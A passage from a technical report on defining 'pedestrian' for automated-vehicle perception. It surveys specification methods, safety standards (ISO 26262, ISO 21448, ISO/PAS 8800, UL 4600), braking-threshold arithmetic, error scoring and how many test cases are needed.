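Tests by the American motoring organisation AAA partly fill that gap. The tests used what AAA calls Class 3 clothing, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, which road workers and first responders commonly wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. AAA also found that cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2025, up from none in 2019, so braking systems as a whole had improved a great deal.

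Officials usually wear clothing of this kind to meet Article 6's requirement that they be identifiable at night. If the clothing causes a detector to miss the person, the car cannot judge their authority or interpret their gestures. Developers therefore need to test detectors on signallers in their real working clothes, at night and under street lamps. Tests with the standard US dummy cannot reveal this fault because it wears a black top and blue trousers.

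## Specifying a category that has no complete definition

A complete written definition of "pedestrian" would settle most of these cases in advance. Some safety engineers argue that nobody can write one, at least not in a form software could follow. If they are right, pedestrian detection does not fit ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics and software.

Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a safety goal, such as not hitting pedestrians, and refine it into requirements for the car, then for its software, then for each component. At every step they check the new requirements against the ones above. If the chain is complete, showing that each component meets its requirements is evidence that the car meets the goal.

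### A gap in the chain

In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued that object recognition leaves a gap in this chain. Nobody can describe every object and its class, so developers collect samples and the software generalises from them. Tests can then show that the software handles the samples correctly, but not that the car meets its safety goal. With a neural network, testing every neuron before training would show only that each neuron works correctly.

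In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) apply a general argument about object classes to pedestrians. They cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. They therefore consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" an incomplete requirement, because it is unclear which conditions all pedestrians, and only pedestrians, meet.

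Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much this matters by judging which of the methods recommended in ISO 26262 would still work. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable, even if engineers can read the software's logic. With a full specification but an unreadable neural network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, and they give no figure for the combination.

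The claim that "pedestrian" has no complete definition is more convincing for images than for words. Legislatures define pedestrians in a sentence or two, and a company could likewise decide that anyone pushing a bicycle is one. But nobody has written a rule that takes the pixels of any street image and always identifies the pedestrians correctly.

Small changes in the wording of a definition can greatly affect which road users it covers. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" may be closer to what developers intend. This change adds scooter riders and wheelchair users, but also everyone sitting in a car.

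The white paper also treats the dataset as part of the specification. This is a fair description of practice, since labelling rules largely determine what a detector learns. But Salay and Czarnecki warn that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may contain too few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

Spanfelner and colleagues would accept that some failures are unavoidable and measure how often they occur. Developers would list the conditions that make recognition harder, test combinations of them, and compare the failure rate with an agreed limit. This is sensible, but deciding whether reporting a scooter rider as a pedestrian counts as a failure requires a definition of a pedestrian, which is missing.

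Another option is to write the requirement without the word "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki point out that engineers could fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it without machine learning. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. It is not enough for deciding whether to wait at a crosswalk, or which of two obstacles to hit when the car cannot avoid both. "Obstacle" also has borderline cases, since a reflection in a shop window can appear in lidar data as a solid object behind the glass.

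### Partial specification

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already proposed relaxing the requirement for a complete specification for software that must perceive its surroundings. Engineers would instead write a partial specification, a set of conditions that settles whether some cases belong to a category and leaves the rest to be learned from examples.

Suppose a classifier F takes an image I and answers yes or no to whether it shows a pedestrian. A sufficient condition S picks out definite pedestrians:

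if I satisfies S, then F(I) = yes.

A necessary condition N rules out things that are definitely not pedestrians:

if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies N.

Salay and Czarnecki's example of a sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. Their example of a necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet (2.44 metres). They say that both hold with high likelihood, although the formulas allow no exceptions. The table applies the two conditions to some awkward cases.

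| Case | Has the parts and stands | Under 8 feet | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | No | Yes | None, left to training |
| Scooter rider | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Shop mannequin | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Reflection of someone standing | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Adult of 1.75 metres on 80-centimetre stilts | Yes | No | Both yes and no |

Salay and Czarnecki mention the wheelchair user, and this case is not a problem, because a sufficient condition need not cover every pedestrian. The stilt-walker creates a contradiction by meeting the sufficient condition but not the necessary one. Their own rule requires a partial specification to leave at least one permitted answer for every valid input, so anything that meets the sufficient condition must also meet the necessary one.

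An adult carrying a child on their shoulders usually stays within the 2.44-metre limit. If the adult is 1.8 metres tall, the top of the child's head is at about 2.15 metres. A taller adult carrying a child with a raised arm could exceed the limit. The software could also overestimate an ordinary person's height. In the earlier example, a camera would estimate the person on the loading platform to be 2.6 metres tall. Developers could raise the limit to 12 feet (3.66 metres), but it would then exclude little besides trucks, buildings and trees.

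These errors matter because of how Salay and Czarnecki propose to use the conditions. In one design, the height rule is a fallback. When the trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a simple program accepts the report only if the object is under 8 feet tall. This errs on the side of caution for most objects, but the detector is likely to have low confidence about a stilt-walker, and the rule would then reject a correct detection. In another design, the program checks the conditions first and passes only the undecided cases to the detector. If it checks height first, the stilt-walker never reaches the detector. Such rules would be safer if they could only make the system more cautious.

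Constraints from context rely on a figure's surroundings. For example, Salay and Czarnecki say that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road and cannot be in a store window, "because then they may be a mannequin". The window rule contradicts their sufficient condition, which requires classifying the same figure as a pedestrian. It also excludes an employee dressing the mannequin, though this does little harm for driving.

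Conditions can also apply to many images at once. If developers know the distribution of people's heights in a city, they can compare it with the heights of the labelled pedestrians. A shortage of people under 1.2 metres would suggest that the dataset has too few children.

An invariant is a change to the image that should not affect the answer. If g is the change, then

F(g(I)) = F(I).

Adding snow to an image or shifting the whole image one pixel to the right should not change its label. These invariants are easy to test because the tester doesn't need to know the correct label. But a detector that never reported a pedestrian would pass every such test.

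*Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* applies a similar idea over time. In its example, when the software labels an object a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it should keep that label for the next five frames or detect a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. This rule allows for someone getting off a bicycle without specifying when they become a pedestrian. A similar rule for vehicles could have flagged the alternating labels in Tempe.

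### The grounding problem

Software can't check whether an object has two legs until it can tell which pixels show a leg. Salay and Czarnecki write their sufficient condition as a logical formula, but point out that "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head" are as hard to specify as "pedestrian", which they call the grounding problem. Whether a stilt or a prosthesis counts as a leg is the same kind of question as whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian.

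Turning a sentence into logic can also change its meaning. The formula leaves out the standing posture, and it requires the legs, arms and torso to be connected but not the head. Read literally, it would accept a mannequin with its head on the floor beside it.

As a partial remedy, they suggest describing a body as a jointed wire frame, which people can inspect and software can match to an image. The software still relies partly on examples to learn the parts. The frame also wouldn't exclude mannequins, because manufacturers give them human proportions. Adding "alive" to the condition would exclude them, but a camera can't directly check whether something is alive.

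### Maps of the concept

In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) proposed extracting a generally accepted benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in datasets and trained models. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) then built such a benchmark from text.

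Researchers collected words that occur near "pedestrian" in Google Books, or that online reference tools relate to it, and kept the 303 closest to it in meaning. They then searched 1.3 million tweets for sentences linking these words and built a map of 78 terms and 339 relations, such as a bus hitting a wheelchair.

The researchers noticed that "wheelchair" was in the map but missing from four of the five datasets they examined. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to a training set, retrained a standard detector and tested it on 106 new images. The share of labelled people it found rose from 87.2% to 94.3%, and the share of its detections that were correct rose from 15.3% to 76.4%. Part of the second gain may be because the test boxes enclosed the person and the chair together, whereas the original detector had learned to box people alone. On ordinary images, the share of people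 it found barely changed.

The experiment is a good argument for adding wheelchair images. It is weaker evidence that the map describes pedestrians well, because a developer could have thought of wheelchairs without a map. The topics the researchers identified in the tweets include "Uber accident" and "collapsing bridge", because people often write about pedestrians when something has gone wrong.

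A link in the map also shows that two terms are associated, but not that one is an example of the other. The map includes both "wheelchair" and "tunnel", and its links do not establish that a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian while a tunnel is not. The Google Books search covered works printed up to 2000, before electric scooters were common. Few people would describe a mannequin or a reflection as a pedestrian, so a map of frequent associations will probably miss the things that detectors mistake for people.

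### Human performance as the standard

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) bases its requirements on human perception. If a change to an image does not affect how people perceive it, it should not affect the software either. Each requirement specifies a change, the range within which people cope with it, and the outputs that must stay the same or change to match. For example, when a pedestrian moves to the right in the image, the box around them should move too, but the label should not change.

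In a demonstration on one street image, a formula that models human vision indicated that people could not see added noise with a variance up to 0.067. Noise with a variance of 0.001 made a detector label a sign as a traffic light and find a car it had missed before.

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the formula's verdict with the answers of about 2,000 people. For visible changes that make an image worse, they measured the size of the change as

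Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF, short for visual information fidelity, is 1 for an image as good as the original. For artificial frost, their requirement is that accuracy must not fall as long as Δ is at most 0.84. They tested 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had not detected.

The participants looked at images of cars, so the limits may not apply to pedestrians. The scoring also depended on an existing definition of a car, taken from the dataset's hierarchy of labels. A classifier that answered "jeep" or "minivan" was counted as recognising a car, but one that answered "grille" was not. For a pedestrian version, someone would have to decide whether scooter riders count as pedestrians before scoring it.

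The 2020 paper covers only changes that a formula can express, so the method does not yet apply to changes of clothing. These include costumes and the reflective strips that kept two of the three cars in the IIHS tests from braking.

At night, human vision may be too low a standard. In Tempe, the lidar detected Herzberg about three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's recording. A standard based on what people could see in that recording would have been lower than what the car's sensors achieved.

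### Requirements from a driving scenario

Gauerhof and colleagues, who wrote the 50-metre requirement quoted earlier, narrow the problem by considering only a car approaching a crossing in the UK in daylight. They require the training images to show pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads", in a sufficient range of ages, sizes and poses.

They checked these requirements against JAAD, a public dataset recorded in North America and Eastern Europe. It includes children and a man pushing a buggy, but nobody with a disability, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. In most images the pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on the dataset had an average miss rate of 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The main strength of the approach is that it produces findings a developer can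 act on.

The wording still leaves room for argument, because cyclists and delivery robots may also use crossings. Each box must also contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. An annotator cannot apply this requirement to the man with the buggy without knowing whether the buggy counts as part of the pedestrian.

Gauerhof and colleagues deliberately leave out a requirement to avoid unnecessary stops. Their list therefore does not cover mannequins or reflections, where the likely error is a needless stop.

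### Tracing numbers down to the component

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, worked on lane markings instead of pedestrians, but they give the most detailed example of a full chain. A simplified version looks like this:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within a safe area of the road, failing less than once in 100 million hours |
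| Perception software | Misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, finding more than 91% of markings, with more than 99.5% of detections correct |

Each requirement has a stated reason that links it to the level above, so an engineer can question any step. Some steps do need questioning. The researchers calculate that accuracy should be at least 0.973 if errors tend to persist, but settle on 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system. They also limit the mean squared error of the detected positions to 0.66 metres. A squared error is in square metres, and a value of 0.66 would allow a typical error of

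√0.66 ≈ 0.81 metres,

which is more than the limit it was meant to enforce.

Lane markings suit this method because road authorities paint them to a standard. To exclude debris and scraps of worn paint, the researchers set a threshold of 30 centimetres, the minimum length of a standard broken marking. No such measurement separates pedestrians from everything else. The chain could still be useful for pedestrians. The researchers note that missing someone on the pavement may be harmless while missing someone in the car's path could be catastrophic, so a developer could set different limits for the two cases.

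### Three cases for every method

The next table compares what each method requires for a scooter rider, a mannequin and a reflection.

| Method | Scooter rider | Mannequin | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial specification, with the example conditions | Pedestrian | Pedestrian in the road, contradictory in a shop window | Pedestrian |
| Concept map | A link at most, no label | Probably not in the map | Probably not in the map |
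| Human performance | Same label in frost as in clear weather | Same label in frost as in clear weather | Same label in frost as in clear weather |
| Driving scenario | In the training images, if scooter riders may use crossings | Nothing | Nothing |
| Traced requirements | An error limit, once someone has chosen the class | An error limit, once someone has chosen the class | An error limit, once someone has chosen the class |

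Only the partial specification assigns a label in all three cases. It gives the mannequin in the road the label that fits the braking tests, but it labels the reflection as a person although no one is there. The other methods mostly depend on a decision someone has already made.

That is a reason to combine them. Once a team has decided how to classify scooter riders, it can use a driving scenario to check whether the training images include enough of them, human performance to check whether the label still holds in bad weather, and a traced requirement to set how many riders the detector may miss.

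### What practitioners report

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022 for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. They recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, so the answers show which problems occur but not how common they are.

Breaking requirements down came up in every interview. Practitioners could often estimate how accurate the software had to be from what the car had to do, but they found it much harder to say how precise the annotations had to be. Annotators also labelled unusual cases inconsistently. One interviewee described confusion over which lane a car is in while it is changing lanes, which is a simpler question than whether someone with one foot on a scooter is a pedestrian.

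Another interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset covered "not just enough children, but also enough variety of children". The team could divide children by the size of their bounding boxes or by their surroundings, for example, and each would give a different measure of coverage. The requirement for a "sufficient range" of pedestrians in the crossing scenario leaves the same question open.

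Some practitioners had given up on writing the requirements first. One expected to start with rough requirements and learn through real-world testing how the car should behave. This can work for common situations, which a test fleet encounters every day. For rare ones, developers may learn what the car should do only after a collision. They can also address familiar problems too late, as Uber did with jaywalking.

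## Rules for assigning a borderline case

A team can choose among four policies for how its car should treat scooter riders. It can widen the pedestrian class to include them, give them their own class, replace the single label with several attributes, or make the car avoid every solid object without classifying it. Each policy suits some borderline cases better than others, and one car can combine several policies.

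### Four policies

Widening the pedestrian class takes the least work. Unusual people share a label with hundreds of thousands of ordinary pedestrians, so the detector needs fewer examples of each kind, and nobody can be left out for fitting neither of two classes. This works well for people who differ from other pedestrians mainly in appearance, such as someone in a dinosaur suit.

Rejecting a detection because its speed doesn't match its label works badly for people who don't move like typical pedestrians. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, describes a detector that labels a skateboarder a pedestrian and then rejects the detection because no pedestrian should be moving that fast. In the example, a separate braking system with its own sensors still reduces the danger. A better rule would keep the object and treat the unusual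 speed as evidence against the label.

Adding classes avoids that mistake, because a skateboarder class can have its own speed limits. ISO also has a technical report that classifies the devices vulnerable road users ride, which could serve as a starting list. The difficulty is teaching a detector to recognise a class from few examples. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, trained detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the benchmark's ten. Their best system combined a lidar detector with a camera detector that had learned from extra images. These are its average precision scores, out of 100:

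| Class | Within 30 m | Beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.2 | 63.9 |
| Personal mobility | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Stroller | 42.0 | 40.5 |
| Child | 37.0 | 1.5 |
| Police officer | 18.7 | 0.0 |

A score near zero may mean that the system detected a distant child but labelled the child an adult, rather than missing the child entirely. An earlier method from the same team most often mistook rare classes for the most common class in their group. The test may also contain very few distant examples. But a car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 39 metres to stop. A rule that applied only to objects labelled "child" would usually take effect too late for the car to stop this gently.

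Ma and colleagues also replaced the camera detector's output with the correct answers. The average score for the rarest classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6, so the lidar detector had already located many of these objects, and naming them was the harder task.

Attributes make a wrong label less harmful because the software reports separately whether a living person is there, how they might move and whether they are directing traffic. In one failure that Ma and colleagues show, the lidar detector labelled a police officer an adult, the camera detector labelled the officer a construction worker, and the combined label was wrong. All of these labels describe a person on foot, so a system with attributes would have been right about the person's presence and possible movement, and it could have left open whether they were directing traffic.

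Detectors can already produce overlapping labels. Ma and colleagues trained one to give each object three labels at once, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". Developers can convert many existing labels with a lookup table, for example by turning "wheelchair" into "person, rolling". The conversion fails where an old label mixes different kinds of movement, as Scale AI's "Pedestrian with Object" does, so annotators would have to look at those images again. Developers also need a rule for impossible combinations of attributes, such as "no person" and "directing traffic".

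A rule to avoid every solid object needs no definition of a pedestrian. It protects a man with a handcart and a rider who has fallen off a scooter, and it finally made a Cruise robotaxi brake in 2023. However, it does not make the car wait for a woman at the kerb, because she is not yet in the way. It also makes the car brake for harmless debris.

*Detecting What Matters* (2025) tries to solve the debris problem by sorting unfamiliar objects into harmful and harmless ones without naming them. The model scored only 0.344 out of 1 on harmless objects, mainly because it also reported many pieces of background as harmless objects. When it confused the two groups, it most often labeled an object harmful one or two frames too early, which is the safer error.

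The most sensible design assigns attributes to whatever the detector recognises and has the car avoid every other solid object in its path. A developer who can use only one label for people should widen the pedestrian class and rely on measured speed.

### What the safety standards require

The current ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers weaknesses like leaving scooter riders out of a specification. The 2019 version, now withdrawn, sets two conditions for accepting a known weakness. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the team's target, and the system must not regularly behave dangerously in any particular situation. ISO's example is a structure that always makes a car brake too hard, and a statue beside a crossing could be one. The same reasoning should rule out a detector that consistently misses people travelling backwards in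 wheelchairs, even if they are too rare to affect the overall figures.

The second condition matters because the document also includes a "globally at least as good" principle, which allows a new system to carry a higher risk from one hazard if the risks from others fall enough. A developer who used only this principle could accept more collisions with wheelchair users in return for fewer with everyone else.

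ISO also includes a borderline depiction, an optical-illusion drawing of a child running into the road, which some places use to warn drivers to be careful. The drawing can fool a camera too. The suggested remedies are radar and an analysis of how points in the image move as the car approaches, which shows that the drawing is flat. A car with this remedy doesn't slow down for a drawing meant to slow drivers, so some engineers might prefer it to slow slightly.

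ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers vehicle systems that use AI. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the standard with a training set that lacks a kind of animal because nobody specified that it should be included. When that animal appears on the road, it is the triggering condition that exposes the gap in the specification. A wheelchair user would expose the same kind of gap if the training set included none.

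Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a stop-sign detector for BSI, the British standards body. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Requirements of the same form also suit the detection of people.

A third requirement is ambiguously worded. Where there is no sign, the software "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but the literal wording allows a false sign in almost every frame. Even the intended limit would permit a false detection about every three seconds at 30 frames per second, so the tracker would have to filter them out.

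UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), or UL 4600, works more like a checklist. Koopman, quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, calls it a list of "Did you think of that?" items. According to the scope published by GlobalSpec, a developer must consider every item and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the vehicle need not cope fully with every situation. The scope also covers changes in the types of object on the road, so a team should revisit its argument when a new kind of scooter becomes popular. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and according to ANSI's summary, design teams should add their own items.

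IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out which assumptions a developer must make about how other road users move. It divides them into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles. An overview from IEEE (2022) lists the same kinds of limit for all three vulnerable groups when they cross the road: their maximum speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to respond. The choice of group for a scooter rider therefore affects only the values a developer enters for these limits.

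Those numbers should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Choosing them is hard even for ordinary pedestrians. The studies listed in the overview give average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crosswalks, a maximum of 4.6 for one group of people crossing elsewhere, and a maximum of 12.4 for people running. At these speeds, a person covers 4.5 to 37 metres in three seconds. The highest speed is about the peak speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a car that allowed for it everywhere would hardly move in a city.

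### When to brake

Once the software has estimated the probability p that a person is in the car's path, the decision to brake depends on the cost of each mistake. If the car brakes and nobody is there, the cost is C_false. If it drives on and somebody is there, the cost is C_miss. Braking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which is the same as

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

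Suppose a needless emergency stop with nobody behind does 1 unit of harm and hitting a person does 1,000. The car should then brake whenever p, the probability that the object is a person, exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. These figures are only illustrative, and a team would have to defend its own.

A needless stop is riskier when another car is close behind. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. Another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of them. The agency does not record how many of these followed needless braking.

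The formula also assumes that braking prevents the collision completely. If it prevents only a share r of the harm, the threshold becomes

C_false ÷ (C_false + r × C_miss).

| Response | C_false | Share of harm prevented | Brake if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, gentle braking | 0.1 | All | 0.01% |
| Emergency stop, nobody behind | 1 | All | 0.1% |
| Emergency stop, nobody behind, too late to avoid contact | 1 | Half | 0.2% |
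| Emergency stop, car close behind | 10 | All | 1% |

Gentle braking needs the least evidence because a mistake does little harm, but it prevents the collision only if it starts early. The car should therefore slow down at 60 metres for a figure it is unsure about, instead of waiting until it is certain at 20. The third row also counts against Uber's decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Under these assumptions, even a stop that only halved the harm would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%.

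These low thresholds make a car brake needlessly on a street full of posters. Suppose a car passes 100 pictures of people, and its detector gives each a 2% probability of being a person in the car's path. With a threshold of 0.1%, the car brakes for all of them.

The threshold fails on such a street because the detector's 2% probability is 2,000 times too high. Perhaps one figure in 100,000 there is a person in the car's path, so braking for 100 figures prevents about 1 unit of harm and causes 100. If the 2% were correct, two of the 100 figures would be real people, and braking every time would be right because it would prevent 2,000 units of harm and cause about 98.

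Raising the threshold to 3% would stop the car from braking for the poster, but the car would also ignore a real woman whom it rated 2% likely to be a person. Correcting the probability with other evidence is better. Suppose the software finds a flat, continuous surface behind the outline 1,000 times as often for posters as for real people. Finding one behind the poster would lower its probability of being a person from 2% to about 0.002%, well below the threshold. Suppose also that lidar measures the depth of a body 50 times as often for people as for posters. That measurement would raise the woman's probability from 2% to about 50%.

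A confidence threshold also helps only if the detector outputs a box for the person. In the CityPersons tests by Feifel and colleagues, 7 of the 44 detectors missed a clearly visible person in the foreground even when the researchers accepted every box with a confidence above 1%. Lowering the threshold further is unlikely to be a practical way to find that person, which is another reason for the vehicle to avoid solid objects as well as detected people.

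Feifel and colleagues also found that the threshold needed to protect nearby people varied greatly between detectors of the same design, so developers have to set it again each time they retrain.

### When the label changes

The software should keep an object's track when its label changes. A new label changes the prediction of what the object may do next, but the positions already recorded are still valid. The software should discard them only if there is evidence that the tracker has combined two different objects into one track.

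While several labels are plausible, the car should plan for every movement that any of their motion models allows. A team might count a label as plausible if its probability is above 5%. Suppose the software gives a figure at the kerb a 70% chance of being a pedestrian and a 30% chance of being a scooter rider. The car should plan for a pedestrian's sharp turns and a rider's acceleration, because neither model covers both. As the tracker measures the person's movement, it can rule out paths that would require impossible braking or turning.

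This rule works only if the software allows for a wide range of movement by "unknown" objects. In Tempe, combining the predicted paths for "vehicle" and "other" would not have helped, because the software predicted that vehicles would follow their lane and unknown objects would stay still. When the lidar first detected Herzberg, 5.2 seconds before the impact, she was about 8 metres from where the car would hit her. If the software had been set to allow for unknown objects moving at 2 metres per second in any direction, it would have covered 10 metres of movement in that time and could have begun to slow the car.

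Wide models can also stop a car from making progress. Anybody on a narrow pavement could step into the road within a second, and IEEE's overview raises the question of whether a human driver would expect them to. A reasonable compromise is to use the widest model to choose the car's speed and side gap, but require movement toward the road, or some other sign of danger, before an emergency stop.

The software should switch to a more cautious label immediately, but switch to a less cautious one only after a delay. If a figure's label changes from "mannequin" to "person", the car should respond at once. Before changing the label from "person" to "mannequin", the software should wait for perhaps a second of consistent evidence. A figure whose classification keeps alternating between the two is then still treated as a person.

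The car may brake unnecessarily for a mannequin during the one-second delay. Engineers could reasonably choose half a second or two seconds instead, depending on the car's speed and how often their detector's classification changes.

### Twelve cases

The table applies the three questions to twelve cases. The last column gives the decision on which careful engineers are most likely to disagree.

| Case | Could a person there be hurt? | Movement to allow for | Priority or authority | Main disagreement |
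|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Yes | Walking, or riding off | Yield as to a pedestrian | When to expect cycling speed |
| Electric scooter rider | Yes | Up to the local scooter limit, or faster if measured | Local law, or yield if unsure | Yielding without a legal duty |
| Wheelchair user | Yes | Any direction, including backwards | Yield as to a pedestrian | Top speed to assume |
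| Stroller | Assume yes | With the adult, or rolling alone | Yield as to a pedestrian | Stroller with no adult nearby |
| Child | Yes | Running without warning | Yield as to a pedestrian | How slowly to pass |
| Person lying in the road | Yes | None, or getting up | Stop and wait | When to call for help |
| Mannequin in the lane | Assume yes | None, unless something moves it | No priority, but avoid it | How hard to brake |
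| Picture on a bus | No, once confirmed as a picture | Same as the bus | None | How much evidence to require |
| Reflection in a shop window | Not where it appears | Mirrors a real person's | None at that spot | Slowing for the hidden person |
| Delivery robot | No, but people nearby could be | Up to the local robot limit | Local law | How hard to brake |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes | On foot | Obey | Evidence needed for "go" |
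| Road worker digging | Yes | Stepping back into the lane | Leave room and pass slowly | How much room |

A team might program the vehicle to yield to the scooter rider at every crosswalk, even in California, where the law generally does not count him as a pedestrian. This protects him if the software misclassifies the scooter or applies the law incorrectly. But yielding only when in doubt is easier to defend, because a driver behind may not expect the stop and the rider may already have decided to wait.

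How hard a car should brake for a mannequin in its lane can depend on how much an engineer trusts the detector. If the software is 99% certain that the object is a mannequin, there is a 1% chance that it is a person. With another car close behind, that is almost exactly the braking threshold in the earlier example, so an engineer who trusts the estimate could choose moderate braking. But detectors judge unfamiliar people badly, and an engineer who takes this into account would make the car stop.

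Each row can become one or more perception requirements. These three use illustrative figures:

- **Scooter rider.** "The software shall report a person in at least 95% of frames in which a scooter rider is visible within 50 metres, and shall allow for movement at up to 25 km/h until it has measured the rider's speed."
- **Picture on a bus.** "The software shall dismiss a figure as a picture only after one second of consistent evidence that it belongs to a larger flat surface with nobody in front of it, and shall wrongly dismiss fewer than one real person in 1,000."
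- **Officer directing traffic.** "After an officer has signalled the car to stop, the software shall keep the command active until the officer or remote staff release the car, even if it loses sight of the officer or changes the officer's label."

The scooter requirement does not specify whether the rider is a pedestrian, so a detector could label him a cyclist, a scooter rider or simply a person and still meet it. The 50-metre distance is about 11 metres longer than the gentle stop from 50 km/h calculated earlier. A car on a faster road would need a longer distance.

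### Scoring harmful confusions

Checking such rules requires a score that separates dangerous mistakes from mild ones. Under average precision, the usual score, a child labelled an adult counts as a child the detector missed. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, proposed a version that gives partial credit for confusing similar classes, and Ma and colleagues developed it further.

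Their method arranges the classes in a tree, with children, adults and police officers grouped under "pedestrian". A strict score counts every wrong label as a false positive. A more lenient score ignores confusion between classes in the same branch, and the most lenient ignores confusion between any two classes. The table gives all three scores for their best system.

| Class | Strict | Ignoring confusion within the branch | Ignoring all confusion |
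|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Construction worker | 63.9 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Stroller | 45.4 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Child | 32.1 | 44.7 | 44.9 |

The child score rises by more than 12 points when confusion with other pedestrians is not counted as an error, and hardly rises after that. Many of the errors are therefore mix-ups between children and other pedestrians.

However, even the lenient scores penalise some confusion between children and adults. The score for children considers only boxes that the detector labelled "child". An adult labelled "child" does not count as an error, but a child labelled "adult" counts as missed. The score for adults ignores that wrong label but gives no credit for finding the child. To learn whether a car would have braked, a developer also needs the share of children for whom the detector reported any person at all.

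Developers can then weight each type of error by the harm it is likely to cause. Suppose one detector labels ten children as adults and misses none, while another misses one child and labels the rest correctly. The second makes a tenth as many errors. But if labelling a child as an adult has a weight of 10, because the car takes less care around adults, and missing a child has a weight of 1,000, the first detector has a total harm score of 100 and the second 1,000.

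The weights should also depend on where the person is. *EPSM* (2025) rates how critical each object is before scoring the detector, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also considers how soon the detector finds each object. According to both papers, a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes another approach, which runs the planner once with the detector's output and once with the correct answers, then compares the two plans. A labelling error is weighted by how much it changes the car's plan. But the result depends on the planner. If the planner treats children and adults alike, labelling a child as an adult doesn't change the plan, so the test misses the error. The paper instead scores the boxes directly and checks its score against collision rates in simulation, which is a better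 test of whether a score is meaningful.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share m of wheelchair users. The probability that it finds n of them in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. If testers observe no misses, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Setting

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n for large n. This gives the 300 faultless trials mentioned earlier for a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. A single miss among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

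A detector that found all 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes would appear, by this rule, to have a miss rate below 0.6%. But the boxes are repeated views of the same people and could come from as few as 13. If each person counts as one independent trial, finding all 13 gives an exact upper limit of 21% on the miss rate. If developers kept half of those people for training and the detector found the remaining six, the limit would be 39%. Even if the test included 50 people and the detector found them all, the limit would be about 6%.

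Repeated frames add so little because the same cause can spoil all of them. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, consider a detector that is right 90.2% of the time and accept a detection when at least two of three frames agree. If the frames are independent, the combined result is right

0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 ≈ 97.3%

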